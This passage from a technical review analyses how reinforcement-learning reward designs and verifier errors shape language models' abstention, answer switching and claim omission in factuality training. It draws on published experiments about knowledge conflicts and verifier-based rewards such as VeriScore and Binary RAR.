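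Trained models respond to these payoffs, though not exactly as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues tried abstention payoffs of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and their model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions. Jha and colleagues trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions and tested them on about 100. As the payoff for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3, the stronger model's abstention rate rose from 0% to 41% and the weaker model's from 0% to 100%. Mohamadi and colleagues used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. At λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

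Training can also apply a different threshold from the one the designer chose. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for models that have nearly stopped answering. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. After division by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if the verifier accepts it and −2.65 if not, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. The effective threshold is therefore 50%. If the designer set the penalty λ at 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, training will still encourage answers with a 50% to 82% chance of acceptance.

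### Acceptance is not truth

All these thresholds apply to the chance that the verifier accepts an answer. In the puzzles this is practically the chance that the answer is correct. In fact checking the two can be far apart. If the model is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $s_T$ of true answers and $s_F$ of false ones, then

$$q = p\,s_T + (1-p)\,s_F$$

The Bayes calculation above used illustrative rates, with the verifier supporting 68% of true claims and 10% of false ones. At those rates, a model that is 95% sure of an answer has only a 65% chance of credit under a support-required reward. If answering requires at least a 50% chance of credit to be worthwhile, the model needs to be at least 69% sure. At λ = 2 it needs to be 98% sure. At λ = 5 no answer is worth giving, because the threshold is 83% and even an answer that is certain to be true has only a 68% chance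 of support.

If the designer instead treats unverifiable answers as accepted, the reward encourages too much answering. With the same rates, the verifier accepts 98% of true claims and 60% of false ones. At λ = 5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the model is about 61% sure, although the penalty was meant to require 83%. At λ = 1, answering has the higher expected reward even when the answer is certainly false, because the verifier doesn't contradict 60% of false answers.

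In TruthRL, a model trained with a language-model grader abstained on 24% of questions and answered 57% correctly. When Wei and colleagues replaced that grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on about 96% and got almost none of the rest right. The rules probably rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference, although the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

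Some newer methods vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, which could make false rejections more harmful. *TIAR* (2026) proposes an abstention reward of 1 when every attempt at a question fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also uses an estimate of how often the model answers each question correctly, and gives a larger reward for abstaining when that estimate is low. If the estimate came from a verifier that rejects the correct answer, a question that the model always answers correctly would look impossible, and abstaining on it would receive the largest reward available.

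In a longer response, the equivalent of abstaining is to leave a claim out, and the threshold depends on the rest of the response. If $S$ of its $N$ claims are supported and the reward is precision, adding a claim with chance $q$ of support raises the expected reward only if

$$\frac{S+q}{N+1} > \frac{S}{N}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{S}{N}$$

In the biography of Mary I, where 17 of 20 claims are supported, another claim needs at least an 85% chance of being supported to avoid lowering the expected score. A true detail with a 68% chance lowers it, however confident the model is that the detail is true. The required chance is lower if the reward also increases with the number of supported claims.

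### The optimum under a drift penalty

Payoffs give the direction of the push but not how far the model moves. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes it possible to calculate an end point. At the optimum introduced earlier, each reply's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a constant $c$ to keep the total at 1, gives

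$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + c = 0$$

so $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant.

Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose that before training, the model gives the true answer 90% of the time, the rival 4%, the hedge 3% and "I don't know" 3%. Let β be 0.2, as in Yue and Vance's experiments. A reply's starting probability is then multiplied by $e^5$ (about 148) if the reply earns 1, by $e^{2.5}$ (about 12) if it earns 0.5, and by 1 if it earns 0.

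Under the support-required reward, when the checker contradicts the truth, the four products are 0.90 for the truth, 0.04 × 148 = 5.94 for the rival, 0.03 for the hedge and 0.03 × 12.2 = 0.37 for "I don't know". Dividing each by their total, 7.23, gives the truth 12% and the rival 82%. If the truth is unverifiable, the rival's product is only 0.04 and the total is 1.34, so the truth gets 67% and "I don't know" rises to 27%.

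| Reward | Verdict on the truth | True answer | Rival | Hedge | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 90% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Support-required | Contradicted | 12% | 82% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Support-required | Unverifiable | 67% | 3% | 2% | 27% |
| Contradiction-only | Contradicted | 6% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Contradiction-only | Unverifiable | 90% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Three-level | Contradicted | 0.1% | 99% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
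| Three-level | Unverifiable | 17% | 1% | 1% | 82% |

When the checker cannot verify the truth, the contradiction-only reward leaves the model unchanged, because all four replies earn 1. When the checker contradicts the truth, the model gives the true answer even less often than under the support-required reward (6% of the time rather than 12%), because the hedge and "I don't know" now earn the full reward too. But the model also gives those two replies more often, so it states the falsehood 38% of the time instead of 82%.

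The three-level results are more extreme only because the rewards are twice as far apart. Doubling the gap between rewards has the same effect as halving β.

Under the support-required reward, the model learns to give an unverifiable true answer less often only because abstaining earns more than 0. If "I don't know" earned 0, all four replies would earn the same reward and the true answer would stay at 90%. But the trainer would then have no way to teach the model to abstain when it really is guessing.

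The results are sensitive to β. Under the support-required reward, the rival becomes more likely than a contradicted truth once β is below about 0.32, and "I don't know" becomes more likely than an unverifiable truth once β is below about 0.15. The table's β of 0.2 falls between these thresholds, which is partly why the two cases look so different there. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. At 0.04, the optimal policy almost always gives the rival in the contradicted case and "I don't know" in the unverifiable one.

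The outcome also depends on how often the model gave the rival at the start. Suppose it knows the date well, giving the true answer 94% of the time, "I don't know" 3% of the time and 1554 only 0.1% of the time. If β is 0.2 and the checker contradicts the truth, the true answer falls to 63%, "I don't know" rises to 25% and the rival rises to only 10%. The rival would have to start above about 0.25% to end up more common than "I don't know". So a contradiction may lead mostly to abstention on facts the model knows very well, and switching is a greater danger for facts it recalls less reliably.

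### From the optimum to a real training run

Real training stops well before this optimum. Yue and Vance train for 120 steps with 32 questions per step, drawn from a set of 750, so each question comes up about five times and the model answers it about 41 times in total. In another experiment, their grader rewarded some arbitrarily chosen wrong answers. Among wrong answers that the untrained model had given in 2 to 7 of its 32 samples, 21–26% became the trained model's final answer if the grader rewarded them, compared with 0.5% if it didn't. Correct answers presumably kept their credit, so this doesn't test the formula directly, but it shows that a rewarded rival answer often doesn't become the model's final answer within a run of this length.

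One obstacle to switching is that the model may not sample the rival. If the rival has a 4% chance on each try, a group of eight includes it only $1 - 0.96^8$, or 28%, of the time. Over five visits to the question, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 80% if the probabilities stay the same, but they may not. In a group with seven rejected true answers and one "I don't know", the abstention gets the same advantage of 2.65 that a supported rival would have got in its place. If "I don't know" comes up first, the model may move toward abstaining before it ever samples the rival, even though the rival would have earned twice the reward.

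Abstention can also be too rare to learn. On open-ended mathematics problems, the smaller model that Jha and colleagues trained said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training and never afterward, with an abstention payoff of −0.25. It began to abstain often only after they had first fine-tuned it on examples with "I don't know" as the target answer.

GRPO also has a somewhat different optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO still multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reply's advantage. The factor is not exponential, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation and its drift penalty behaves like a KL divergence measured in the opposite direction. Changing both features recovers the formula above. The percentages in the table are therefore only a guide for GRPO, although replies with higher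 rewards still become more likely relative to those with lower ones.

The calculation also doesn't cover new questions. It assumes that the probabilities for each question can change independently, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Che and colleagues study what happens when the questions share a tendency to answer or abstain. With independent probabilities and a small drift penalty, the model would learn to answer questions above the threshold and abstain on the rest. With a shared tendency, it can instead move toward abstaining on everything if answering every question would lose points on average.

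They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using short factual questions and a training mixture designed to meet that condition. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they made it answer anyway, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 100%. The drift penalty didn't prevent the collapse because its pull toward answering, like the reward signal, fades as answering becomes rare. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, where learning stops once every response in a group is an abstention because the rewards are then equal.

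False rejections make this condition easier to meet. Suppose a model answers 70% of its training questions correctly. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, answering everything earns an average of 0.4 per question. If the verifier credits only two-thirds of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate falls to 47% and answering everything loses about 0.07 per question. Training with these payoffs doesn't always lead to collapse. The models in TruthRL's main runs were trained with them and still answer most questions, and Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data may not meet the condition.

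## What conflicts between documents and memory predict

Under the payoffs above, a model does better to switch answers when a verifier contradicts the true answer and supports a rival, and to abstain when the verifier finds no evidence. Researchers have studied a similar choice outside factuality training by showing a model a document that disagrees with its parametric knowledge and recording which answer it gives. A contradictory document is the nearest counterpart of a "contradicted" verdict, and an irrelevant or missing one is the nearest to "unverifiable". Nearly all of these experiments use short or multiple-choice answers, not claims taken from longer text.

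### Two early results that seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with a passage containing the answer and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

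Most of their models were versions of T5, a language model that they fine-tuned to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured reliance on memory with the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies that give the original answer and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and gave the original up to 20% of the time. A model fine-tuned on questions about news articles gave the original up to 75% of the time. The ratio excludes the remaining replies, which gave another answer. In a sample of 40 of these replies, nearly half gave an answer that did not appear in the passage. On questions from the training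 data or similar to it, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the crude editing explained this result. They had eight models answer questions and write a passage supporting each answer, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own passage. Each model then chose among its remembered answer, the opposing answer and "Uncertain".

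When the passages had swapped names, the models mostly kept their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. With two fluent passages that contradicted the remembered answer and none that supported it, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's remembered answers on PopQA were wrong about half the time, so some of the changed answers were improvements.

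Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to clues that a swap leaves behind. For example, a passage that calls London the capital of the USA may still mention the Washington Monument, which hints at the original answer. Their result is better evidence than a comparison between the two papers because they tested both kinds of passage on the same models. But the fluent passages also gave more support for their false answers. One that called Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France cited the French government's website and placed the royal palace in Néma.

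The models' training differed too. Longpre and colleagues found that the worse the retrieved passages were during fine-tuning, the more a model later relied on memory. When they added passages with swapped names to the training data and counted the swapped name as the correct answer, the memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

The amount of evidence also matters. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models read several retrieved passages, and only 2–15% memorization remained after the experimenters had altered all of them. But even one passage supporting the remembered answer can make a large difference. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4's ratio rose from 8.9% with no supporting passage to 50% with one passage for its answer and two against, and to 65% with one on each side.

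### What decides which answer wins

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies mixed up three situations: the model sees only a document, its own answer is also in the conversation, or the instructions settle which source it should use. The experiments covered 450 PopQA questions, with a single false sentence as the document. One named John Farrow, who died decades before the series began, as the director of *Breaking Bad*.

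The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of subjects by Wikipedia page views. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous | Instructed to use its own knowledge |
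|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 | 51 |

A bare false sentence was usually enough to make a model give the false answer, even for famous subjects. Once a model had given its own answer, the subject's fame made a clear difference for four of the five models. Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, three of them almost always ignored the same sentence.

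These figures don't show how often a model keeps a true answer when a document contradicts it, because without a document the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. Jeripity Venkata also attributes the difference between the two early results to coherence, but the new experiments didn't vary coherence.

The plausibility of a conflicting passage also matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used questions with more than one defensible answer and identified the one that each model consistently gave. They then supplied passages that agreed with that answer, opposed it plausibly or opposed it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative would be the pull of Mars's gravity and an absurd one would be a dance party. Conflict had little effect when the task was to copy out a sentence,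 but it lowered scores on every task that required knowledge. When the task called for its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd opposing one and 33.7% with a plausible opposing one.

GPT-5.2 did far worse here than GPT-5.5 did on Jeripity Venkata's similar test. Both the models and the evidence differ, and a realistic passage about a disputed question is harder to dismiss than one unsupported sentence. The score also measures agreement with the model's original answer, which may be false.

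*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on facts that models do know. The researchers selected 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most tempting wrong option. Given these articles, the models usually chose the article's answer in all three subjects. Across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. Those responses were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

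Knowing a fact therefore does little to stop a model from accepting a plausible document that contradicts it. Reasoning may help, since *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models are more reliable when retrieval returns the wrong documents or when documents conflict with what the model knows.

### Contradictory evidence compared with none

Xie and colleagues also showed models irrelevant passages on PopQA questions for which they had a firm remembered answer. With one such passage, ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" 72% of the time and its remembered answer only 10% of the time. With three passages, these figures were 84% and 6%. Llama2-7B hardly ever chose "Uncertain" and picked an irrelevant answer 92% of the time.

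ChatGPT mostly dropped its remembered answer whether the evidence contradicted it or was irrelevant. Contradictory evidence led it to the opposing answer, and irrelevant evidence led it to "Uncertain". The payoffs under a support-required reward follow the same pattern.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared missing and misleading evidence on the same questions. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters received five passages with each question. In the "missing" condition, no passage contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, four passages lacked the answer, and the fifth was a passage with the correct answer replaced by a false name. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn was changed to describe Anne Archer. Abstaining was the correct response in both conditions.

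When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan then tried other safeguards. The last column of the table shows how often a model declined questions it could answer correctly from good passages when three of the five passages were good.

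| Safeguard | Answered despite misleading evidence | Declined a question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 8.7% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 11.5% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from a confident one given without passages | 13.3% | 55.7% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident answer given without passages | 14.0% | 51.4% |

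The models were told to judge whether the passages contained enough information, and a misleading passage did. Catching the error requires a second source, and the models' own memory was a poor one, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about true parametric knowledge. It mostly shows that small models detect missing evidence far more easily than false evidence.

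### Knowledgeable-R1: training a model to fall back on memory

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to change how a model responds when retrieved text conflicts with its memory. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model retrieved text along with the question. When that text is misleading, the model seldom gives its remembered answer, so ordinary GRPO has few chances to reward that answer.

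The method, called Knowledgeable-R1, gets around this by sampling two groups of answers to each question, a group $M$ written from memory and a group $D$ written with the document in the prompt. An answer earns its reward by matching the correct answer exactly. Training then does three things:

- It adjusts the probability of the answers in $M$ when the prompt contains only the question.
- It adjusts the probability of the answers in $D$ when the document is present.
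- It takes the answers in $M$ and adjusts how likely the model is to give the same text when the document is present.

Write $z_G(r)$ for a reward $r$ minus the mean of group $G$, divided by the group's standard deviation. The three advantages are then

$$A_1 = z_M(r), \qquad A_2 = z_D(r) + z_{D \cup M}(r), \qquad A_3 = z_{D \cup M}(r)$$

Suppose the two groups are the same size, every remembered answer is right and every answer based on the document is wrong. Ordinary GRPO uses only $D$, where all the rewards are equal, so every answer has zero advantage and there is no learning signal. In the combined group, the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so the remembered answers have an advantage of +1 and the document-based answers have −1. The extra term in $A_2$ favors the document when both sources are right, because documents are often more up to date.

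Documents usually help, so remembered answers would often score lower in the combined group and the model would learn to avoid them. To prevent this, the method multiplies negative values of $A_3$ by a factor between 0.01 and 1 that changes during training. In one run, the factor fell to 0.01 within eight steps, which nearly removed the penalty for wrong remembered answers.

In the main experiments, half of the training contexts were correct and half were false. The next table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, grouped by whether the untrained model could answer the question without the context and whether the context was correct. The first figure in each cell is for questions whose contexts contain several conflicts, and the second is for simple one-step questions.

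| Model's own answer before training | Context | Ordinary GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2% / 97.3% | 95.2% / 97.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5% / 62.5% | 79.6% / 66.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2% / 72.0% | 69.1% / 73.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% / 8.6% | 22.6% / 11.9% |

The second row matters most. The model could answer all of these questions without the false context, but with it in the prompt, the untrained model got only 19.8% right on one set and 28.5% on another. On a third set, which required several steps of reasoning, it got 32.5% right before training, 57.6% after ordinary GRPO and 89.6% after Knowledgeable-R1. Across the three sets, Knowledgeable-R1 beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The last row includes some correct answers because "wrong" describes the untrained model, and training also improved the model's answers from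 memory.

Knowledgeable-R1's gain was much smaller on one-step questions, at 3.5 points. The gain also depended on how often the training contexts were false. When only 1% of them were false, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 17.3% of the multi-step questions correctly when given false contexts, compared with 14.3% for ordinary GRPO. These figures include questions the model couldn't answer on its own. When the context contradicted itself, Knowledgeable-R1 did slightly better than ordinary GRPO on Qwen and slightly worse on Llama3.1-8B.

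Irrelevant text did much less damage than false text. On multiple-choice medical questions with unrelated passages, the untrained Qwen model still correctly answered 83.6% of the questions it could answer without passages. The multiple-choice format made this easier, and so did the prompt, which didn't restrict the model to the passages. ChatGPT's shift to answering "Uncertain" in the experiments by Xie and colleagues may therefore have had a lot to do with the instructions to answer from the evidence.

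Knowledgeable-R1 rewards the correct answer even when the document is wrong, whereas a mistaken verifier makes the reward wrong too. The retraining by Longpre and colleagues is closer to the case of a mistaken verifier, because it counted an answer as correct whenever the altered passage supported it. It nearly eliminated reliance on memory, though it used supervised examples rather than rewards. So training can push a model toward its memory or away from it, depending on which answer training treats as correct.

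### When only the verifier reads the documents

In all these experiments the model reads the evidence, but in most factuality training only the verifier does. If a model dates Mary I's accession to 1553 and the verifier relies on a badly edited page that gives 1554, the model gets a lower reward without seeing the page, so it can't weigh or reject that evidence.

The reading experiments overstate the danger that training will switch a model to a rival answer it would almost never suggest itself. A document shows the model the rival answer, however unlikely the model was to think of it, but training can reinforce that answer only if the model produces it unprompted. The model might have a 0.1% chance of naming Taiwan as America's enemy in 1917 on each attempt, which is probably an overestimate. Even then, the answer would have only about a 4% chance of appearing in the roughly 41 attempts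 that Yue and Vance's training gives each question.

The prediction that well-known facts are safer still holds, but for a different reason. Rejecting an answer has no effect if the model gives that answer on every attempt. The prediction that the model will abstain holds only under some rewards. A model can detect that five passages it reads are useless, but during training it can't detect that the verifier found nothing. It shifts toward "I don't know" only if that reply gets a higher reward than its answer, which doesn't happen under a contradiction-only reward.

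The reading experiments also can't show which effects last, because a document affects one reply without changing the weights. A reward changes the weights, so it can affect answers to other questions.

The findings apply more directly to the verifier, which is usually a language model comparing a claim with documents. Its instructions resemble the prompt to use only the document, under which Jeripity Venkata's five models accepted every false sentence. A verifier that can correctly give the year Mary I became queen may still reject 1553 because of one bad page. But Sun and colleagues report that parametric knowledge biases the evaluations of language models used as judges when the context conflicts with the facts. This bias could lead a verifier to accept a true claim despite a bad page, but it could also lead it to reject a true claim that is newer than its training data.

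If verifiers respond to plausibility as other models do, they will accept believable errors in documents more readily than absurd ones. Believable errors are also the ones the model in training is most likely to produce by itself. So when a verifier rejects a true claim because it accepts a document's error, that error may tend to be one the model can produce and be rewarded for. No experiment described here tests this directly.

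The analogy is much closer if the policy can search while it answers, because it may then retrieve the same bad page as the verifier. Suppose the page raises the chance that the policy outputs 1554 from 4% to 50%. The chance that a group of eight answers contains both dates then rises from 28% to over 99%, and the verifier rewards 1554 every time. The true date is no longer protected by the policy's failure to sample 1554.

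The model might instead learn to trust retrieved pages in general and still be able to recall 1553 when no page is present. That habit is useful when pages are usually right, just as it is sensible for an unsure model to defer to a reliable verifier. The retraining by Longpre and colleagues raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points on unaltered questions that differed from those in training. But trusting pages in general would also make the model easier to mislead with a false one.

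Search would also let the policy detect when there is no evidence, so it could learn to abstain on those questions without becoming more reluctant to answer the rest. The policy might also find a good page that the verifier lacks. If the verifier reads only pages stored before training, as in the Binary RAR experiments, it still couldn't confirm a true claim based on that page.

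## Whether to pay for claims that cannot be checked

When a verifier can neither confirm nor refute a true claim, a support-required reward gives the claim no credit and a contradiction-only reward gives it full credit. Researchers have trained models with both kinds of reward on long answers that a verifier checks against web pages. The only direct comparison favors the contradiction-only reward, although the two rewards also differ in other ways. Experiments on logic and code instead favor withholding credit, because they show that a model guaranteed a reward for an uncheckable answer can learn to give that answer when it is false.

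### A reward for supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They first sampled ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest precision. Their prompt included a worked example about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, whose reasoning includes a failed attempt to recall how many demonstrators died the day before and then uses "multiple casualties" instead. The training data therefore encouraged vagueness before any reward did. In the second stage, they trained the model using GRPO with the VeriScore-based reward on about 4,000 more questions, sampling four answers to each.

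That reward combines precision, detail (weighted by λ) and a bonus for relevance (weighted by μ). Contradicted and unverifiable claims lower precision equally. The table shows results for different weights, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
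|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

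The model with the best precision had the worst win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read its answers and found general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The relevance bonus mostly fixed this, and their main model uses precision and relevance without the detail term. Fine-tuning alone had raised precision to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then restored the lost detail and added more.

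*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproduction study, gives a less favorable assessment of a reward of this kind. It finds that the relevance term contributes little, so a true claim that doesn't address the question gets as much reward as one that does. This may be partly because the bonus depends on a single yes-or-no judgment of the whole answer. Once an answer is good enough to get the bonus, extra off-topic facts don't lower the reward unless they reverse the judgment.

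The number of unsupported claims fell by half, but nobody knows how many of the lost claims were true. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model generated the claim that its emergency department has over 170,000 visits a year. The trained model's answer included only the claim that the department is one of the busiest in the city. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues count the figure as a hallucination, so here the vaguer statement was an improvement. But the reward would also favor the vaguer statement if the figure were correct and the search had failed to find it.

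The evaluation of the trained model also used VeriScore, with different language models to extract and judge the claims, and no human checked the results. A model that drops whatever VeriScore can't confirm will look more accurate on this test even if the dropped claims were true.

### Binary RAR: a reward unless something is contradicted

Chen, Asai and colleagues use Qwen3-32B as the verifier for Binary RAR, their all-or-nothing reward for responses that don't contradict the retrieved documents. They instruct the verifier to allow reasonable inferences and background information that the documents don't mention.

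Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions from real conversations with chatbots, using Binary RAR as the reward in one run and VeriScore in another. All figures in the next table are percentages.

| Test | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: claims without support | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| WildHallucinations, on often obscure subjects: claims without support | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
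| Average of these two | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| PopQA: wrong answers | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level multiple choice: wrong answers | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| PopQA: right answers when the model must answer | 20.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| GPQA: right answers when the model must answer | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality: win rate | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The 2026 abstract by Chen, Asai and colleagues gives relative reductions of 39.3% for long answers and 54.4% for short ones, consistent with these figures. The first three rows come from checking individual claims, and the next four come from short or multiple-choice answers. For long answers, Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore is small, at only 0.3 points on WildHallucinations. The lead was larger for the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose average fell from 66.2% to 46.9% with VeriScore and to 37.7% with Binary RAR.

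The test for long answers was stricter than the reward. It counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, including claims that the evidence didn't mention, which Binary RAR never penalizes. After training with Binary RAR, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, even though the model could have filled its biographies with uncheckable details without penalty. The number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

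Under binary RAR, an extra claim can never raise a reward that is already 1, but it can reduce it to 0. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being contradicted, independently of the others. A biography with 30 claims then has a 21% chance of earning the reward, and one with 14 claims has a 49% chance. An unverifiable claim brings no penalty and no extra reward.

The same arithmetic explains why the model could cut false claims and keep most of the true ones. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the verifier contradicts 40% of false claims and 2% of true ones, so leaving out a false claim multiplies the chance of the reward by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, while leaving out a true one multiplies it by only 1.02. But if the verifier often contradicts true claims of some kind, training also encourages the model to leave those out.

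Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the model filters out uncertain statements without losing content. The averages for supported claims fit that conclusion. But their test counts an unverifiable true claim as incorrect, so it can't detect when the model drops one. If 10% of the 16.2 missing unsupported claims were true, the average biography would have lost 1.6 true claims, eight times the measured loss of 0.2 supported claims.

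### What happened on short questions

After training with Binary RAR, the model responded "I don't know" to 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions when the instructions allowed it. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

On PopQA, the model answered 26.8% of questions wrong and abstained on 55.2%, so it answered 18.0% right. When it had to answer, it got 20.6% right. The option to abstain thus reduced right answers by roughly 2.6 points, while training reduced wrong answers by 44.4 points. (The first figure is approximate because the two tests used different prompts.) These results don't show whether the lost answers were ones the model knew well or lucky guesses.

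Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, so more abstention is expected. With the VeriScore reward, a refusal would get no reward for precision under the formula of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, because it contains no claims. Yet the VeriScore model gave wrong answers to only 43.6% of PopQA questions. It was right about 20% of the time when it had to answer, so it must have declined more than a third of the questions. A model that has learned to leave doubtful claims out of long answers may also decline short questions when it is unsure, even if training never rewarded outright refusal.

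### What else differs between the two rewards

The two rewards in the direct comparison differ in more than how they treat unverifiable claims. VeriScore checks each claim separately and gives a graded score, whereas Binary RAR gives the whole response a 0 or 1. The next table applies each rule to a biography with 20 true claims. The "conflict-only" column shows a variant of VeriScore that rewards the share of claims the verifier doesn't contradict. Both VeriScore columns omit the detail and relevance terms to keep the arithmetic simple.

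| Biography | VeriScore: supported share | Conflict-only VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One claim unverifiable, 19 supported | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| One claim contradicted, 19 supported | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The contradicted claim left out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The contradicted claim kept, 20 supported off-topic claims added | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 |

Binary RAR is the most lenient rule when the verifier finds no evidence about a claim, and the harshest when the verifier wrongly reports a contradiction. The last row shows why a graded score encourages padding, since adding twenty irrelevant facts recovers half of the points lost to one contradiction. Adding them recovers no points under Binary RAR.

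The verifiers also used different amounts of evidence. The VeriScore run retrieved four passages of 256 tokens for each claim, so a 30-claim biography could bring in up to 120 passages. Binary RAR retrieved eight passages of 512 tokens for the entire response. A search based on a whole biography can easily miss the page needed to check a minor detail. The verifier then fails to catch some false claims, but it also has fewer chances to wrongly contradict a true one.

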